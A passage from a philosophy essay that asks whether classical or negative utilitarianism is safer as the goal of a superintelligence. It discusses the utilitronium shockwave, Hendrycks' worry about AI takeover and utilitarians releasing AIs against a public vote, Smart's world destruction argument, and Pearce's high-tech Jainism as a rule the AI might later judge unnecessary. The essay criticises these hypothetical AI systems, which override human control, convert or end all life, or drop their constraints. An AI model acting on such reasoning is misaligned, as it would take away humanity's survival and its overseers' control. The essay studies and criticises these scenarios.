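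The pleasure lost in these bargains can be estimated from the illustrative figures used earlier, in which 1,000 units of matter produce 100,000 units of pleasure as utilitronium and 9,500 as a far-future civilisation. Leaving matter to the civilisation therefore gives up 90.5 per cent of the pleasure that matter could have produced. Pearce doesn't say how large his island would be, so the table is based on the assumption that it is one solar system in a galaxy of 100 billion similar ones, and that the shockwave never leaves that galaxy. Another assumption is that the super-beneficiaries are as efficient as utilitronium.

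| Proposal | Share of matter kept | Share of possible pleasure lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce's island (one solar system) | 1 part in 100 billion | about 1 part in 110 billion |
| Bostrom's preserve (the Milky Way) | 1 part in 100 billion | about 1 part in 110 billion |
| Shulman and Bostrom's split | 1 part in 10,000 | about 1 part in 11,000 |

A strict maximiser would still refuse to spare the Milky Way, because it compares total pleasure. Every 1,000 units of matter it spares lowers the total by 90,500 units of pleasure, whether there are a hundred billion other galaxies to convert into utilitronium or none.

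The maximiser might agree to a reserve for tactical reasons. If people would otherwise fight the shockwave, giving them 0.01 per cent of everything would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 50 per cent to just over 50.005 per cent. Once the shockwave had succeeded, though, the maximiser would gain by converting the reserve, so the inhabitants would need a protection that it could not undo.

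People who are unsure which moral theory is true have a sounder reason to compromise. Setting aside a reserve would sacrifice almost no utilitarian value, and it would save nearly everything that matters to anyone who wants humanity to survive.

### Accepting the shockwave or rejecting the theory

Some utilitarians accept the conclusion outright, as in the LessWrong post *hedonium is ai alignment*. They trust the judgement that pleasure is good more than they trust their reaction to a universe with nobody in it.

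The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks draws the opposite lesson in *Suicidal Compassion*, published in September 2026. He argues that if AIs could feel more pleasure per watt than humans, total utilitarianism would favour giving them all our resources, even if humans died out. He warns of a "hedonic shockwave" that would turn galaxies into data centres full of blissful AIs. Pearce thinks digital computers can't feel anything, and his utilitronium is not a population of digital minds. If he is right, a shockwave of data centres would kill everyone and produce no pleasure.

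Hendrycks worries mainly about people who work at AI companies. He says many influential employees hold views inspired by utilitarianism, and he points to marriages, a shared house and past roles in the effective altruism movement, especially among leaders at Anthropic. This evidence shows social ties to a movement whose members disagree about ethics, but it doesn't show that anyone at these companies wants a shockwave. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction.

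He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and people who hold that belief do not necessarily want to maximise pleasure.

His argument about risk is stronger, because it doesn't require anyone to want extinction. Suppose keeping humans in control guarantees a future worth 1 unit of well-being, while handing power to AIs gives a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 10 and an 80 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0. The expected values are 1 and 2, so someone who maximises expected well-being would hand over power. AI Frontiers gives the example of a public that votes to limit AIs' power. Utilitarians who thought the vote would waste an enormous amount of future well-being might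 be tempted to release the AIs anyway.

In an EA Forum discussion called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one contributor replied that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively. The contributor added that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing, might mostly suffer or might fail to create a flourishing future. These are good reasons for caution now, but better evidence could remove them. They therefore don't address the objection that replacing humanity would be wrong even if the AIs were certain to be happy.

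The contributor mainly complained that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism is wrong because he and others dislike where it leads. The contributor observed that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison shows that dislike alone can't settle whether the theory is wrong, particularly among people who benefit from the existing arrangement. But slavery had victims whose interests the owners ignored, while refusing to launch a shockwave leaves no comparable victims, because nobody who exists would feel the bliss it would create. A classical utilitarian has to argue that failing to create happiness is as serious as taking it away.

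Another contributor argued that replacing humanity with happy AIs is a poor reason to build a superintelligence, because a misaligned one would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's well-being. Even a utilitarian who wants a shockwave therefore has reason to wait, since a failed attempt could destroy humanity and leave nothing of value in its place.

Hendrycks proposes Eigenism as an alternative to utilitarianism. Under Eigenism, each person weights others' well-being by how closely they are connected, so parents may favour their children and humans need not give way to happier AIs. A critic on the EA Forum replied that people often feel closer to others of their own sex, race or nation, so the theory might justify prejudice. The critic says that Hendrycks denies Eigenism supports racism, but that the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about 75 per cent of the moral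 weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. If so, Eigenism avoids the shockwave but has its own repugnant implication.

In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement the essay criticises, describes a slower route to a similar end. Torres fears that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade policymakers to grant AIs moral standing, giving them an excuse to put human needs second. This could happen without a shockwave or any plan to end human life. Torres's argument is about how people might misuse concern for AIs, and it leaves open whether AIs can be conscious.

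Most people who find utilitarianism useful neither accept the shockwave nor abandon the theory. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) observes that people usually ignore the theory's known problems and apply it where those problems don't arise. For example, it is easier to apply to a tax on billionaires that pays for poor people's health care than to a choice between humans and a vast number of insects. Smith expects AI to make the hard cases more difficult to ignore. A legislator can vote against a policy the theory recommends, but a machine built to maximise pleasure would make no exceptions unless its designers had specified them in advance.

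## Whether negative utilitarianism escapes the same objection

Pearce thinks negative utilitarianism is safer because people could one day fulfil all its obligations. In his 2005 essay for BLTC Research, *The Pinprick Argument*, he says that once suffering had ended, a negative utilitarian would have met every moral responsibility. A classical utilitarian in the same happy world would have to keep creating more happiness forever. Twenty years later, he told Joy that negative utilitarianism therefore doesn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation with a utilitronium shockwave.

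Negative utilitarianism escapes the objection only if it gives happiness no value. Lexical negative utilitarianism gives priority to reducing suffering, but counts happiness when suffering is equal. A blissful civilisation and the utilitronium made from it would both be free of suffering, so a lexical negative utilitarian must prefer the utilitronium because it contains more pleasure. If the conversion hurt nobody, the lexical theory would require it, just as classical utilitarianism does.

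Pearce could reply that only suffering matters, as he often says. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), calls this position absolute negative utilitarianism and objects that it is indifferent to happiness. He imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its inhabitants only the pleasures of muzak and potatoes. On the absolute view, someone who could prevent the loss would have no reason to do so. Pearce counts disappointment as suffering, so he could say that the inhabitants would miss what they had lost. But Ord's objection still applies if they forget it. Pearce must either give happiness some weight, which revives the argument for the shockwave, or give it none and be indifferent to the sublime future he hopes for.

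### The world destruction argument

The usual objection to negative utilitarianism comes from R. N. Smart's short 1958 article *Negative Utilitarianism*, a reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Some people would certainly suffer if they lived on, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian would have to call it the ruler's duty. Smart thought everyone else would call it wicked. A classical utilitarian could at least object that the weapon would destroy a great deal of happiness.

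Ord argues that the destruction needn't even be painless, because a violent end would cause little suffering compared with what everyday life would otherwise bring. Most people want humanity to continue because they think life contains something good, and a strict minimiser can't give that reason. The theory has similar implications for a single death. Ord says a negative utilitarian must think that his mother's death would be about as good as ending all her suffering and letting her live out her days in bliss. Her family's grief might count against it, but the death itself would still benefit her.

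Magnus Vinding, who argues that reducing suffering deserves priority, answers Ord in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*. Vinding says that several negative utilitarians deny that their theory recommends destroying the world, and that what a theory implies in a thought experiment can differ from what it recommends in practice. But Smart's ruler is a thought experiment that leaves out practical obstacles, so those obstacles don't change what negative utilitarianism implies about it.

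Vinding also argues that classical utilitarianism has worse implications, since it would justify creating any amount of extreme suffering if that made enough very happy people even happier. Many readers will find this at least as repugnant as a painless end to the world, but it doesn't make Smart's case any more acceptable.

Vinding's last and most useful point is that someone can believe both that suffering matters more than happiness and that killing people is wrong. On that view, the ruler must not use the weapon. The view keeps the priority of suffering, which was Ord's stated target, but it is no longer negative utilitarianism, because the right act is not always the one that produces the least suffering. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) instead replaces negative utilitarianism's hedonistic account of value with one based on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

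### Replacing everyone with happier beings

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, accepts that negative utilitarianism has troubling implications about killing but denies that classical utilitarianism, which he calls traditional utilitarianism, does any better. In his Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill every sentient being on the planet and replace them with new ones, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. The replacements would have more total well-being, perhaps only slightly more. Traditional utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right.

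Suppose life on Earth would contain 100 units of pleasure and 40 of suffering if left alone, while its replacements would have 300 and 90. Replacement would raise the surplus of pleasure over suffering from 60 to 210, so a classical utilitarian would go ahead. A negative utilitarian choosing between these two futures would refuse, because suffering would more than double. Knutsson uses cases of this kind to show that negative utilitarianism doesn't simply justify killing everyone more often than classical utilitarianism does.

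In a variant called Suboptimal Paradise, which Knutsson credits to Pearce, the people who would die have no suffering in their lives. The utilitronium shockwave is an extreme version of this case.

Knutsson finds the traditional utilitarian's killings harder to excuse. Killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Creating extra happiness doesn't seem a good enough reason to kill. This is partly persuasive, but the injured animal benefits from its death and the attacker is a threat to others. Most people Smart's ruler would kill would be neither in agony nor dangerous, and they would want to live.

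Knutsson's argument defends negative utilitarianism only against classical utilitarianism. Someone who has already decided to be one kind of utilitarian or the other can't use world destruction as a reason to choose the classical kind. Though Knutsson doesn't claim this, his argument also gives anyone who thinks it is wrong to kill everyone, whatever happens afterwards, an objection to both theories. That objection matters to people still deciding whether to be utilitarians.

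Knutsson also answers the tie-breaking problem by doubting that any experience is better than neutral. When he examines his own best moments, he finds relief, sometimes mixed with excitement about the future, but nothing he would call positive. If he is right, utilitronium is impossible and there is no happiness to break a tie. Pearce can't use this answer, because he wants a world of superhuman bliss.

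### While suffering exists

For now, suffering is everywhere, and Pearce accepts much of Smart's argument. In his 2005 essay, he concedes that if someone could destroy the world painlessly, a negative utilitarian would be "logically compelled" to accept its destruction. His belief that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it supports the same conclusion.

In his essay on longtermism, Pearce describes a counterpart to the utilitronium shockwave. Some physicists have speculated that empty space could drop into a more stable state, and that the change would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. Pearce observes that on some "neo-Buddhist" versions of negative utilitarianism, deliberately causing this would be a form of long-term planning, a "nirvana shockwave" that painlessly ended all suffering. Like the utilitronium shockwave, it would end intelligent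 life, but it would leave nothing behind instead of bliss. Pearce mentions it to show how differently classical and negative utilitarianism might plan for the future, and he prefers gradients of bliss himself.

Pearce gives several reasons why negative utilitarians shouldn't try to end the world. One is that nobody could plan it painlessly, since even thinking about such a project causes distress. But that distress would be tiny compared with the centuries of suffering he expects if the world continues, and a ruler who kept the plan secret would cause hardly any.

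His main reason is that it can't be done. The world, he told Joy, "has no OFF switch", and he called deliberately triggering the change in empty space science fiction. People who campaign for something impossible waste time they could spend relieving suffering. This is a good argument about how negative utilitarians should behave today, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence with their theory would be safe. Pearce imagines a classical utilitarian superintelligence that can convert whole galaxies into utilitronium. A fair comparison must give the negative utilitarian one the same powers, and an agent that could convert every inhabited planet could presumably also leave every planet lifeless.

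He also argues that voluntary extinction would fail because people who refuse to have children on principle leave no descendants, while those who love life have families. Selection would therefore defeat a movement that relied on persuasion, but it would have no effect if a single agent acted once and succeeded, because no one would survive to reproduce.

A negative utilitarian has a stronger reason to keep some intelligent life alive. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them. Even if every sentient creature on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. There may also be suffering on other planets, and Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve it. A negative utilitarian superintelligence would therefore want to preserve whoever could best carry out the rescue. If that was the superintelligence itself,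 it would not have this reason to preserve anyone else.

### After suffering ends

Pearce's claim that his theory is safer looks strongest in a world where nobody suffers. Ord thinks the lexical theory is callous even there. In Ord's utopia, somebody pricks a thumb on a rose thorn while enjoying the scent, and the pleasure outweighs the pain. A lexical negative utilitarian would have to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent that one prick.

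Pearce discussed a similar objection in 2005. He replied that talk of pinpricks trivialises a theory about torture and despair, since the real world contains both. That reply no longer works once torture and despair have gone. He also pointed out that classical utilitarianism has a pinprick problem. If all the world's pleasures and pains balanced exactly, a classical utilitarian would seem to be required to end the world over a single extra pinprick. But this happens only when the two are finely balanced, whereas someone who strictly minimises suffering would have to end the world over one pinprick however happy it was.

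The pinprick doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that in the far-future civilisation from the earlier example, where nobody suffers, there is a one-in-a-million chance that suffering will return and amount to 10,000 units. The expected suffering is 0.01 units. Stronger safeguards might cut the chance to one in a trillion. Suppose too that a superintelligence could end the civilisation, or convert it into utilitronium, painlessly and without risk of failure.

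| Option | Chance that suffering returns | Expected suffering | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the civilisation | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 9,500 |
| Keep it with stronger safeguards | 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001 | 9,500 |
| End it painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convert it into utilitronium | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

In this example, an absolute negative utilitarian would reject both ways of keeping the civilisation and wouldn't care which of the other outcomes happened. A lexical negative utilitarian and a classical utilitarian would both choose utilitronium. If utilitronium were impossible, only the classical utilitarian would keep the civilisation, and both kinds of negative utilitarian would end it.

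The result depends on the assumption that ending the world carries no risk. If the attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong and causing 1,000 units of suffering, the expected suffering would be 1 unit, a hundred times more than from leaving the civilisation alone. The civilisation might also prevent suffering on other planets. A negative utilitarian could therefore have good reason to leave it alone, but only as long as they estimated that doing so would lead to less suffering.

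A threshold could make the theory less sensitive to mild suffering. In this version, which Ord thinks Pearce holds, enough happiness can outweigh mild suffering but no amount can outweigh the worst. A small risk of pinpricks would no longer justify ending a happy world, though a small risk of agony still might. Ord objects that agony can be reduced to a pinprick through a long series of barely noticeable steps. If no amount of happiness can outweigh the agony but some amount can outweigh the pinprick, then a tiny change in the intensity of the pain or the number of people who feel it must make an infinite difference. Otherwise, there must be some small improvement that no amount of added happiness could equal.

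Pearce expects that people will eventually make suffering physically impossible. He told Joy that a civilisation could use multiple genetic safeguards to ensure that pain never recurred. If the chance of recurrence really were zero, an absolute negative utilitarian would have no reason to end the civilisation, and Pearce would be right that such a person has no duty to destroy it. But they would have no reason to protect it either. An agent that is indifferent between a living civilisation and an empty planet is a poor guardian, because a trivial consideration could decide its choice.

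His other answer is that happy people would protect themselves. In his essay on longtermism, he argues that ending suffering would turn everyone into "fanatical life-lovers", and that negative utilitarianism might come to seem like a mental illness from the past. He notes that defeated tyrants as well as depressives have wanted to bring the world down with them. A happier population would plausibly be less likely to destroy itself. But the same argument defends classical utilitarianism equally well, since people who love their lives would also refuse to become utilitronium. Their love of life also wouldn't protect them from a superintelligence that had adopted either theory earlier and kept it.

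Pearce acknowledged this danger in his 2026 talk, writing on one slide that "Abolitionist ASI is a potential x-risk" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). On the same slide, he asked whether life in its present form should be "reprogrammed or retired", and what the difference is. The difference matters considerably to people who want to survive. A year earlier, Pearce had told Joy that present-day humans should be either reprogrammed or retired.

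A negative utilitarian superintelligence could become dangerous sooner than a classical one. To launch a utilitronium shockwave, a classical superintelligence would first have to find out what bliss is made of, and until then it would have reason to keep civilisation going. A negative one would not need that research, and Pearce says that ending all life would be easier than reprogramming the biosphere. On the other hand, he guessed in 2005 that at most a few thousand people accepted the label "negative utilitarian", and he writes that classical utilitarians in the effective altruism movement have much wealthier backers. If programmers give a machine one of these theories, it is therefore more likely to be the classical one, though this depends on who holds the theories and could change.

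### High-Tech Jainism

Jainism is an ancient Indian religion whose followers take great care not to harm any living thing. Some sweep the ground before them to avoid treading on insects. In The World Transformed's *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), Pearce borrowed the religion's name for his hope that genetic engineering and AI could extend the same care to all sentient life. By 2026 he was proposing high-tech Jainism as protection against both kinds of superintelligence, with the sanctity of sentient life written "both in law and in code".

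Pearce supports this rule even though he calls living things, himself included, "Darwinian malware". *High-Tech Jainism* (Pearce and Davis, 2023), an interview named after the essay, discusses his reasons. He thinks that people are too fallible to decide case by case who should live, and that twentieth-century history suggests they cause less suffering when the law treats life as inviolable. He doesn't think life is literally sacred. Philosophers call his approach indirect utilitarianism, because it pursues the best results through rules instead of calculating them each time. Pearce says the indirect version of his theory collapses into the plain one, since suffering remains the only reason for having the rule.

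*High-Tech Jainism*, which Gómez Emilsson and Pearce wrote together at a meditation retreat in Mexico, adds that a reverence for life does not constrain people who can switch it off when it suits them. Venomous scorpions in the retreat house immediately put this to the test. Pearce was dismayed that the organisers were killing them. Gómez Emilsson ordered tools for carrying them outside but kept killing as a last resort, in case a scorpion escaped near people too deep in meditation or too heavily medicated to look out for themselves. That may well have been the right decision, but it involved the kind of weighing that the rule was supposed to prevent.

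Knutsson explains why indirect utilitarianism can't answer the world destruction argument. A good rule might stop most people from killing, but the theory would still say that killing everyone was right if it had the best results. The best rule can also differ between people, so it might be best for a president or dictator to be willing to make an exception when the stakes were enormous. Knutsson's point applies to both classical and negative utilitarianism. It applies even more strongly to a superintelligence, because Pearce defends the rule by appealing to human frailty, and an agent that predicted consequences far better than people do would have less need of it.

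Either theory could justify adding the rule, because the people who build the superintelligence are fallible. Classical utilitarians might fear that a mistaken shockwave would destroy a happy civilisation and leave unfeeling matter in its place. Negative utilitarians might fear that a botched attempt to end suffering would cause more of it. Both would have reason to make the rule hard to remove, because a superintelligence might wrongly conclude that it no longer needed the rule. But if its designers somehow knew that this conclusion was right, their theory would require them to let it break the rule. Both groups can therefore justify the rule as a precaution, but not as a permanent limit on an agent that makes no mistakes.

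The wording of the rule would matter too. A ban on killing would allow a classical utilitarian superintelligence to convert every lifeless planet and star, much as Pearce's compromise would by sparing only the inhabited region. It would also allow a negative utilitarian superintelligence to prevent births until nobody was left. Pearce relies on selection to defeat voluntary extinction, but he also wants AI to regulate the fertility of wild animals, and an AI that controlled every species' fertility could stop selection from operating. To prevent this, the rule would have to protect the continuation of life as well as each living creature, and neither theory treats that continuation as good in itself.
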